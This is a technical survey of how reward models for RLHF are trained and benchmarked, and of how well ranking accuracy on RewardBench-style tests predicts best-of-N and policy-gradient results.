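# Evaluating reward models beyond ranking accuracy

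## Reward models and how their rankings are scored

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer for a given prompt. A program can check whether a sum is correct or whether code runs, but it cannot easily check whether a summary is fair or advice is useful, and human graders are too slow and expensive to read every answer that a training run produces. Developers of large language models therefore usually collect a limited set of judgments, train a reward model to reproduce them, and use it to score the rest. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training procedure behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, uses a reward model in this way.

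The ground-truth reward is the quality that developers want to raise. They can seldom observe it, so experiments use a trusted stand-in. The proxy reward is the score that developers actually use, here the reward model's output. Evaluating a reward model means finding out what happens to the ground-truth reward when developers rely on the proxy. Most benchmarks do this indirectly, by testing whether the reward model scores a better answer above a worse one.

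### Training on preference pairs

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard conversion, in which developers add a linear layer that outputs a single number, often in place of the layers that predict the next word. This number normally scores the whole answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also surveys models that score each step of a chain of reasoning, which gives the training algorithm denser feedback.

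Reward models are trained on prompts with two answers each, one "chosen" and one "rejected". A human annotator, another language model or an automatic check decides which is which. The datasets vary widely in size. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on two mixtures, of 270,000 and 80,000 pairs, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used 26 million.

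To turn such choices into scores, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and a reward model $r$, the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Training adjusts the reward model until the observed choices become as probable as possible under this formula, which amounts to minimizing the average of the following loss over all pairs:

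$$\mathcal{L} = \log\left(1 + \exp\left(r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})\right)\right).$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2, its chance rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2, the loss is 2.13. Only the difference between the scores matters, so the scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and 3 to every score for another would not change the training loss.

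Some graders on the leaderboards are instead general language models that receive a written instruction to rate or compare answers, an approach called LLM-as-a-judge.

### Three uses of the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

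Developers apply the same idea to filter training data. They sample answers to a set of prompts, rank them with the reward model, and keep the high-scoring ones for further training.

Policy gradient training makes the heaviest use of the scores. The language model under training is called the policy, and the training algorithm repeatedly samples answers from it and makes those with above-average reward more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

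$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left(r(x,y)\right) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the language model as it stood before this stage of training, and the outer average runs over the training prompts. The left-hand term is the expected proxy reward. The other is a penalty that uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

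$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy favors answers that the starting model would rarely have produced. The coefficient $\lambda$ controls how strongly this divergence is penalized; Malik and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. The penalty helps the policy keep the abilities it already had. It also limits how far training can push the policy toward unfamiliar answers with high scores, where the reward model may be wrong.

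Policy gradient methods do not apply raw scores directly. They convert each score into an advantage, meaning the answer's reward minus the average reward of the policy's answers to the same prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the oldest of the common methods, trains an additional network to estimate that average. Two newer methods dispense with the network and sample a group of $G$ answers to each prompt instead. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer with the mean of the others:

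$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) subtracts the mean score of the whole group, $m$, and then divides by the group's standard deviation, $s$:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - m}{s}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of an answer and a negative one lowers it, in proportion to its size. Take four answers to one prompt, with A the best in truth and D the worst:

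| Answer | True rank | Score | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 4.00 | 1.34 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −1.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 4 | −1 | −4.00 | −1.34 |

The reward model has put B above A, so both methods push hardest towards the second-best answer.

### Ranking accuracy

Ranking accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which the reward model scores the preferred answer highest. For pairs, Razin and colleagues define it as the probability that the reward model and the ground-truth reward $r_G$ agree on the sign of the difference between two answers:

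$$\text{acc} = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\} \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(\text{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \text{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\right)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the signs agree and 0 otherwise. $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which the pairs are drawn. A reward model's accuracy depends on which prompts and answers it is tested on.

Newer benchmarks often compare one preferred answer with several rejected ones. The reward model succeeds only if it scores the preferred answer above all the others. With three rejected answers, random guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there is only one.

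The two definitions can give very different results. Four answers form six pairs, and the reward model in the table above orders five of them correctly (A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D), for a pairwise accuracy of 83%. But it fails the one-against-three test with A as the preferred answer, because it gives B the top score. Another reward model that ranks the answers A, D, C, B would get only three of the six pairs right, no better than chance, but would pass the one-against-three test because it puts A first. The one-against-three result is the relevant one for best-of-4 sampling, since the user sees only the top answer. A training algorithm uses all four scores, so the order of the other three answers matters too.

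Readers comparing published figures need to know which scoring rule produced them. *RM-OPD* (2026), for example, expands each four-answer item of RewardBench 2 into three pairwise comparisons. A grader that gets 90% of such comparisons right, with independent errors, ranks the correct answer above all of the other three only 73% of the time.

### How RewardBench and RewardBench 2 are built

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in 2024 as the first general benchmark for reward models. Until then, developers mostly tested on held-out parts of their own preference data, where disagreement between annotators capped accuracy at roughly 60 to 70%. RewardBench instead consists of answer pairs in which the chosen answer is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected one.

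RewardBench's four main sections hold 2,985 pairs. Chat (358) takes answers of plainly different quality from the chat evaluations AlpacaEval and MT Bench. Chat Hard (456) adds trick items from LLMBar, a dataset designed to fool automatic judges; a rejected answer may be polished but respond to a slightly different question. Safety (740) covers both refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning (1,431) pairs correct code with buggy code, and reference math solutions with faulty ones. A fifth section, Prior Sets, contains older preference test data.

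Accuracy within a section is averaged over prompts, except that mathematics and code count equally in Reasoning, and each dataset counts equally in Prior Sets. The final score is the average of the section scores, with Prior Sets given half weight.

Much of this material came from public sources, which led to contamination. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Preference, a popular training set, contained 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. The dataset's makers removed these pairs in version 0.2.

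Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to avoid such overlap. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots and agreed to share through the WildChat project. The team checked the prompts against 20 widely used evaluations of language models. The answers come from 20 models or from human writers, because reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on.

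| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Score of the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No hallucinations or basic errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right result | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the rubric requires | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Addresses the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
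| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

The labels are based on different kinds of evidence. For Factuality, two language models had to agree on the label, which eliminated around 30% of the items. For Precise instruction following, small programs verify the constraints, and all four answers to a prompt come from the same model so that differences in general quality do not interfere with the comparison. For Math, the team took the majority answer of several models as correct and then checked every item by hand. For Focus, the rejected answers respond to deliberately altered prompts, and the team verified this method rather than the individual items.

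Five of the domains use the one-against-three rule. The Ties domain instead uses prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers.

The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, a rule also stated by Ai2, the research institute that runs the leaderboard. Ties therefore counts for one sixth of the total; *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives its weight as one sixteenth in a footnote. The domains have equal weight but different numbers of items, so one item in Precise instruction following moves the overall score three times as much as one item in Focus. Precise instruction following has only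 160 items, so a score near 66% in that domain has a standard error of almost 4 points, enough to reorder neighbors on the leaderboard.

### The highest scores

When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, the best model in their table, ArmoRM, scored 89.0. In June 2026, Viswanathan and colleagues put the top results at 94% on RewardBench and 84% on RewardBench 2. The RewardBench figure is too low, because Liu and colleagues had already listed 95.1 for INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B in July 2025.

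The figure for RewardBench 2 matches the table of Malik and colleagues, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports the same score for that model, the highest among the conventional reward models in its comparison. Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which aggregates results, lists higher scores for a variant of the same Skywork model, with 97.8 on RewardBench and 86.5 on RewardBench 2. It also lists 92.1 on RewardBench 2 for an unnamed entry. A buyer should trace such entries to a paper and a scoring rule before relying on them.

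RewardBench therefore has little room left to separate strong models, whereas RewardBench 2 still has some. INF-ORM scores 95.1 on RewardBench but 76.5 on RewardBench 2. The averages also hide large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a judge that grades answers against learned written criteria. The judge scored 81.9 on Precise instruction following, compared with 64.1 for the Skywork model in the same comparison, but only 72.4 on Safety, compared with Skywork's 96.7.

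### Order without distance

Ranking accuracy depends on the order of the scores and on nothing else. As Razin and colleagues point out, it disregards how far apart the scores lie. Any change of scale that preserves the order leaves accuracy exactly where it was, and the change need not be uniform. Suppose that the four scores in the example become 4.9 for A, 5 for B, 4.8 for C and −1 for D. The order is still B, A, C, D, so the reward model still gets five of six pairs right and still fails the one-against-three test. The advantages are another matter:

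| Answer | RLOO, original scores | RLOO, new scores | GRPO, original scores | GRPO, new scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | 1.97 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| B | 4.00 | 2.10 | 1.34 | 0.62 |
| C | −1.33 | 1.83 | −0.45 | 0.54 |
| D | −4.00 | −5.90 | −1.34 | −1.73 |

Training on the original scores makes answer C less likely, while training on the new scores makes it more likely, almost as strongly as it does the best answer. Neither an accuracy test on these four answers nor best-of-N could distinguish the two reward models, because both use only the order of the scores.

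Rescaling every score by the same factor has a milder effect. Dividing all scores by ten also divides the RLOO advantages by ten, which weakens the reward's influence relative to the KL penalty. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the change cancels out.

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt also leaves accuracy unchanged. Adding 100 to each of the four scores doesn't change the ranking or the advantages in RLOO or GRPO, because the group average rises by the same 100. The constant does matter when data is filtered with a single cut-off across prompts, because every answer to the favored prompt would pass, including D. The Ties domain is the only part of RewardBench 2 that measures more than order. It compares gaps between scores, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change those gaps.

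## How well benchmark accuracy predicts results in use

Best-of-N and ranking accuracy depend only on the order of a reward model's scores, while policy gradient also depends on the distances between them. Whether higher benchmark accuracy leads to better results therefore has to be tested separately for each use. The case for accuracy as a predictor is strongest for best-of-N.

### Why accuracy suits best-of-N

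A perfectly accurate reward model orders every pair of answers to a prompt as the ground-truth reward does. It is therefore optimal for best-of-N, since the answer it scores highest among N is also the best under the ground-truth reward. Perfect accuracy does not guarantee the best result with policy gradient, which also depends on reward variance, the spread of the scores over the policy's own answers.

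Real reward models make mistakes, and best-of-N can magnify them. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, worked out by how much. They judge a reward model by its pairwise win-rate error. Take two answers to the same prompt, both drawn from the language model $\pi$ that will supply the N candidates. Let $w_r(y,y')$ be 1 if the reward model $r$ scores $y$ above $y'$, ½ if the scores are equal and 0 otherwise, and define $w_{r_G}$ in the same way for the ground-truth reward. The error is

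$$\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\,\left|w_r(y,y') - w_{r_G}(y,y')\right|\,\right].$$

Without ties, this is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order. It equals one minus the ranking accuracy if the test pairs come from the language model's own answers.

Sriraman and Block measure the outcome by comparisons too. The win rate $W$ of a policy is the probability that its answer beats a fresh answer from $\pi$, with ties counting half. For any rival policy $\pi^*$ that one might hope to match, they show that

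$$W(\pi^*) - W(\text{best-of-}N) \;\lesssim\; N\varepsilon \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \mathcal{E}_{M}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi), \qquad M = \frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)},$$

where the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor and

$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\max\left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} - M,\; 0\right)\right].$$

The term with $N\varepsilon$ accounts for the reward model's mistakes. Best-of-N can return a given answer at most N times as often as the language model would write it, so mistakes that affect a share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary pairs can affect up to $N\varepsilon$ of the comparisons that decide the win rate. The $\mathcal{E}_M$ term accounts for sampling too few answers. It is zero if $\pi^*$ never makes an answer more than M times as likely as $\pi$ does, and it shrinks as N grows. A developer should therefore choose N large enough to find good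 answers but small enough to keep mistakes rare. Sriraman and Block also prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other method of choosing among sampled answers can guarantee a better win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N. For people who do not want to tune N so carefully, they suggest sampling many answers and returning a random one from the top 1/M of them. The term for mistakes then grows with M instead of N.

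Huang and colleagues had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal. They assumed that the proxy scores were close to the ground-truth scores in squared error, and they judged the outcome by average reward. Multiplying all the scores by ten changes the squared error but not the answers that best-of-N returns. Sriraman and Block use pairwise error instead, which gives ranking accuracy a theoretical basis for best-of-N.

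A low pairwise error does not ensure a high average reward. Suppose that a language model writes a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 1,000 samples, and that the reward model scores this answer above all others. The reward model would misorder only about 0.2% of random pairs, but best-of-16 would return the dangerous answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 would return it 63% of the time. The win rate counts each dangerous answer as one lost comparison, however much harm it does.

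The bound is also too loose to predict results at realistic accuracies. With 95% pairwise accuracy and N = 16, the term for mistakes is 2.4 before the hidden constant, but a win rate cannot fall by more than 1. According to the theory, the accuracy that matters for best-of-N is how well the reward model orders the language model's own answers, but finding out how well a reward model with 80% or 90% accuracy will do requires experiments.

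### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with best-of-16 results for 113 reward models. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that Ai2 had trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. Each reward model then selected the answer it scored highest. The prompts came from seven standard evaluations covering mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), code (HumanEval+), instruction following (IFEval), factual recall (PopQA), mixed reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) and chat (AlpacaEval 2).

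The average benchmark score and the average best-of-16 result had a Pearson correlation of 0.87. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the results. The Math domain predicted results on the mathematics and code evaluations especially well. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors because, according to Malik and colleagues, none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. Results on IFEval and PopQA were harder to predict than the rest, but they were also only weakly related to results on the other evaluations.

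Two features of the experiment favor a high correlation. The reward models varied widely in quality, and ranking good models above bad ones is easier than ranking good models among themselves. The team also deliberately chose a weak language model. Stronger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, already got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. A developer who applies best-of-N to a strong model on easy tasks can expect a higher benchmark score to bring less improvement than the correlation suggests.

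### The same scores in policy gradient training

Malik and colleagues also used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu 3 preference data. They scored the trained policies on nine evaluations and reported the best checkpoint across various training settings. The starting policy scored 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, a model trained directly on the same preference data without a reward model, scored 60.3.

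| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-based, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu-based, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu-based, trained only on Skywork data | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

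The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores produced some of the worst policies. The top scorer, at 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, although it was the best of the 17 for best-of-16 sampling. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models being trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from the Tulu series. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy were both trained from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in that later training. They repeated the Llama runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

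Mismatched prompts also lowered scores. The two reward models trained only on the Skywork preference data had the right lineage, but their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The policies trained with them scored 1 to 4 points below those in the top row of the table.

Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark accuracy had little effect on how well the trained policy performed. The reward models' scores differ by 19 points, but their policies' scores differ by only 1.2. The reward model that scored 49.8 trained a slightly better policy (60.2) than the one that scored 68.7 (59.8). Reward model quality did matter below that range. The reward model that scored 42.0 led to a policy score of 56.4, and the worst one left the policy far below its starting point.

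The choice of reward models can reverse the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result. Across all 17 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72. For the remaining 14, benchmark score still correlates positively with best-of-16 results, at 0.66. When a benchmark is said to "correlate with downstream performance", it helps to check whether a few deliberately bad reward models account for the correlation.

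Across the 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The Llama-based reward models did well on all of them, so switching to another accuracy benchmark would not have helped. Malik and colleagues advise developers to train their own reward model using the recipe of a high-scoring one, starting from a model in their policy's lineage, instead of downloading the finished model.

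The advice is sensible, but the evidence for a general lineage effect is limited. It comes from one policy and three reward models that share a base model different from the policy's. The study did not train a Llama policy with both kinds of reward model, which could show whether the mismatch or some other weakness made these three worse training signals.

### How the test set changes the prediction

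The experiments above score policies on standard evaluations, which capture only part of what a reward model is meant to measure. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, avoided this problem with a synthetic ground truth. They trained ten reward models on versions of the same preference data, each with a different share of randomly flipped labels. They then used each model in turn as the ground-truth reward, with the other nine as proxies. This gave 90 pairings in which the true quality of every answer was known.

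The team optimized Llama 3 8B Instruct against each reward model, once with best-of-1,280 and once with PPO without a KL penalty. Their measure of success is the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivers:

$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{truth}}) - J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average ground-truth reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimizing the proxy and the ground truth with identical settings. If optimizing the ground truth raises the average from 2 to 6, and optimizing the proxy raises it from 2 to 5, the share is 0.75.

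Accuracy on RewardBench was positively related to this share, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak because proxies of similar accuracy gave quite different results. The most accurate proxy also did not reliably yield the best policy. Its mean reciprocal rank, which would be 1 if it always yielded the best policy and 0.5 if it always yielded the second best, was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy also behaved differently under heavier optimization. With one ground truth, true quality hardly fell as selection grew stricter, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

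The PPO correlations are less stable than two decimal places suggest. For PPO without a KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report 0.61 in one place and 0.48 in an appendix on KL penalties, though they describe the reward models as the same. In the appendix, the correlation was 0.50 with a penalty of 0.01, 0.67 with 0.05 and 0.63 with 0.10. A moderate penalty may well make PPO results more predictable, but the two figures for PPO without a penalty already differ by 0.13.

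#### Prompts

Wen and colleagues then varied the test set to see what would improve the prediction. They compared accuracy in each RewardBench category with results in the same category and in the others:

| Results on | Best-of-N: accuracy in same category | Best-of-N: accuracy in others | PPO: accuracy in same category | PPO: accuracy in others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.56–0.68 | 0.35 | 0.19–0.61 |
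| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.49–0.66 | 0.48 | 0.20–0.58 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.46–0.65 | 0.53 | 0.37–0.46 |
| Math | 0.61 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.15 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.50–0.71 | 0.53 | 0.33–0.52 |

For best-of-N, accuracy on mathematics prompts predicted results on mathematics fairly well, while accuracy on other prompts predicted them poorly. This pattern was clearest for mathematics and weaker for code. For PPO, accuracy on mathematics had almost no relation to results on mathematics. Best-of-N treats each prompt separately, but PPO trains a single policy on all the categories at once, which Wen and colleagues suggest lets the categories influence each other.

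In another test, GPT-4o reworded a growing share of the test prompts while keeping their meaning. This made little difference to how well benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results. For PPO, the correlation fell steadily as the share of reworded prompts rose.

#### Answers

Wen and colleagues conclude that test sets may not need on-policy answers, meaning answers from the model being optimized. They built test sets from the answers of four language models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model being optimized. For PPO, that model's answers gave the highest correlation between accuracy and results in use (0.65, against 0.53 to 0.60 for the other three). For best-of-N, they gave the lowest (0.64, against 0.68 to 0.70), and the original RewardBench answers, which come from many models, gave 0.75. Most of these gaps are about as large as the variation between repeated draws of the test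 sets.

This conflicts with the theory for best-of-N, in which the errors that matter are those on the language model's own answers. The synthetic setup may explain the conflict. Random label flips make a reward model worse at judging answers from any source, so the source of the test answers hardly matters. Commercial and open reward models differ in their training data and base models, and a reward model may judge one language model's text well and another's poorly. The experiment could not have detected this problem.

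The quality of the answers in the test had a clearer effect on prediction than their origin. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the test compared middle-ranked answers with low-ranked ones, and PPO results when it compared high-ranked answers with middle-ranked ones. Wen and colleagues reason that PPO pushes the policy further toward high-reward answers, so the reward model has to order good answers correctly. This explanation fits PPO better than best-of-N, because best-of-N keeps one answer in 1,280 and so also depends on how the reward model orders the top answers.

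#### Answers per prompt

Testing with five answers per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation between pairwise accuracy and results in use, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. More elaborate rank statistics added at most another 0.02. Expected calibration error, which measures how closely the win probabilities implied by the score gaps match the actual frequencies, was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO.

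Five answers per prompt take more work than two, so Wen and colleagues also compared test sets with the same total number of answers. More answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. They then fixed the number of pairwise judgments instead and simulated annotators who sometimes make mistakes. Extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-N, with quickly diminishing returns, but brought no significant benefit for PPO.

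The correlations also depend on why the reward models differ. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted best-of-N results much less well when they varied the size of the training set than when they varied the base model from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They suspect that reward models trained on overlapping data were too similar for accuracy to distinguish. This is a problem for developers, because the leading reward models on a shortlist usually have similar scores.

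### The accuracy paradox

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. To obtain a range of accuracies, they saved each reward model at many points during its training and ran PPO with the saved versions. They found the best policy at a moderate accuracy for all three qualities and all three policy sizes.

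The difficulty lies in how they judged the policies. They used three further reward models as judges, and these were barely better than the best reward models under test:

| Quality | Accuracy of the reward models tested | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

A judge that is wrong in three cases out of ten is a poor substitute for the ground truth. If the judge prefers the policy trained with a less accurate reward model, that policy may be better, or it may have learned behaviors that the judge wrongly rewards.

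Chance could produce a similar pattern. Each experiment has one most accurate reward model and many moderately accurate ones. If all of them trained equally good policies, measurement noise would usually give the highest result to a moderately accurate model. Accuracy also rose with the length of reward model training, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of accuracy from that of other changes during training, such as overfitting or a different spread of scores.

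Chen and colleagues attribute their result to how the better reward models assign rewards, but their measurements show no consistent pattern. With T5-small, the reward model that produced the best policy gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and less variable rewards for factuality, and lower but more variable rewards for completeness. They acknowledge that using one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model architecture limits how far the findings apply.

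The study adds another example in which the most accurate reward model is not the best one to train with, but it does not support aiming for moderate accuracy. The nine well-matched reward models of Malik and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that accuracy matters up to a point and then stops making much difference.

### Specialized benchmarks from 2026

Two newer benchmarks cover areas that general test sets neglect, and both have been checked against results in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what an individual user wants. Its 2,830 prompts come with criteria for what the user hopes to find in an answer. The chosen answer meets these criteria and the rejected one avoids them, but both are otherwise good. Human raters gave the rejected answers at least 4.3 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness,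 but less than 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. No reward model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas.

Ma and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts downstream results by using six reward models with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy. A larger language model graded the answers by the user's criteria. The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. For two older personalized test sets, the correlations were lower, at 0.03 to 0.14. Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy.

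Six reward models are too few to support that conclusion. If someone put six models in random order, the correlation would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time. It would have to reach 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy is based on roughly 1,000 pairs, which makes it fairly precise. But adding pairs doesn't show whether the relationship would hold for a seventh model. The conditions were also favorable, because the benchmark and the downstream check used the same prompts and the same user criteria.

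*PRMB*, by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), covers counseling based on cognitive behavioral therapy. It has 13,893 prompts from 118 cases of six sessions each. The preferred answers are what the counselor said in the source case. Language models wrote the rejected answers to contain subtle versions of 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported. Three licensed practitioners each judged 200 pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

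Reward model rankings on *PRMB* had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with best-of-16 results, averaged over four language models, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The reported significance levels correspond to nine reward models, the same number that have numerical scores on the leaderboard. With so few models, a few changes in rank would close the gap between the two benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also measured quality by BERTScore, an automatic measure of how closely a text resembles a reference, in this case a counselor's answer. PRMB treats the counselor's answer as the correct one too, so some agreement between PRMB and BERTScore follows from the shared reference.

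The table below adds a rough 95% range to each correlation, calculated as if the reward models were independent. Many share a base model or training data, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 90 pairings in the synthetic study reuse the same ten reward models, so no simple range applies to them.

| Benchmark | Use | Reward models | Correlation | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | 113 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
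| RewardBench 2 | PPO | 17 | 0.72 | 0.36 to 0.89 |
| RewardBench 2, without flipped labels | PPO | 14 | −0.72 | −0.90 to −0.31 |
| RewardBench, synthetic ground truth | Best-of-1,280 | 10 | 0.75 | – |
| RewardBench, synthetic ground truth | PPO | 10 | 0.61 or 0.48 | – |
| Personalized RewardBench | Best-of-16 | 6 | 0.26 | −0.70 to 0.88 |
| Personalized RewardBench | PPO | 6 | 0.37 | −0.63 to 0.91 |
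| PRMB | Best-of-16 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.07 to 0.93 |
| RewardBench 2, on counseling | Best-of-16 | 9 | 0.63 | −0.05 to 0.91 |

Specialized benchmarks give better evidence that a general ranking may mean little in a particular field. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads the RewardBench 2 table of Malik and colleagues, but it came 14th of 16 on *PRMB*. The reward model that came first on *PRMB* scores 11 points lower on RewardBench 2. The test format also matters. That model scored the counselor's answer higher in 86% of pairs, but above four alternatives in only 67% of cases.

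### Choosing a test set for each use

For best-of-N, a general benchmark is enough to draw up a shortlist. The final comparison should use prompts from the intended application, especially for mathematics or code, and answers from the language model that will supply the candidates. Sampling those answers takes little effort. The synthetic study found no benefit from using them, but it could not have detected the benefit that would arise if real reward models judge some language models' text more accurately than others'.

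Four or five answers per prompt are a reasonable number for checking whether the reward model puts the best answer first, and further answers soon add little for the same annotation effort. With 500 prompts, a success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points, so smaller differences between candidates mean little. Where a program can check the answers, the developer can replace the proxy test with one that requires no training: sampling N answers per prompt once, letting every candidate reward model choose one, and counting the correct choices.

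None of these studies tested data filtering. If the developer keeps the best answers to each prompt, the task closely resembles best-of-N, so the same test set can be used. Applying a single cut-off score to all prompts also requires scores that are comparable between prompts, and accuracy measured within prompts cannot establish whether they are.

For policy gradient training, a general benchmark is mainly useful for excluding bad reward models. In the experiments of Malik and colleagues, a score of 42 on RewardBench 2 was too low and 50 was sufficient, though the threshold could differ for another policy or set of prompts. Above that threshold, a developer gains more from building the reward model from the policy's own lineage and training it on prompts similar to the policy's than from a few extra points of accuracy.

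Any further accuracy test should use the training prompts in their original wording. The answers should come from the policy, and the test should include comparisons between good and middling answers, because training will move the policy into that range. If annotation is the main cost, two answers per prompt are enough, and the effort saved can go to covering more of the training prompts. Even a careful test of this kind measures only how the reward model ranks answers, so the developer should treat the result as a reason to try the model in a short training run, not as a substitute for that run.

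## Measuring whether scores separate the policy's own answers

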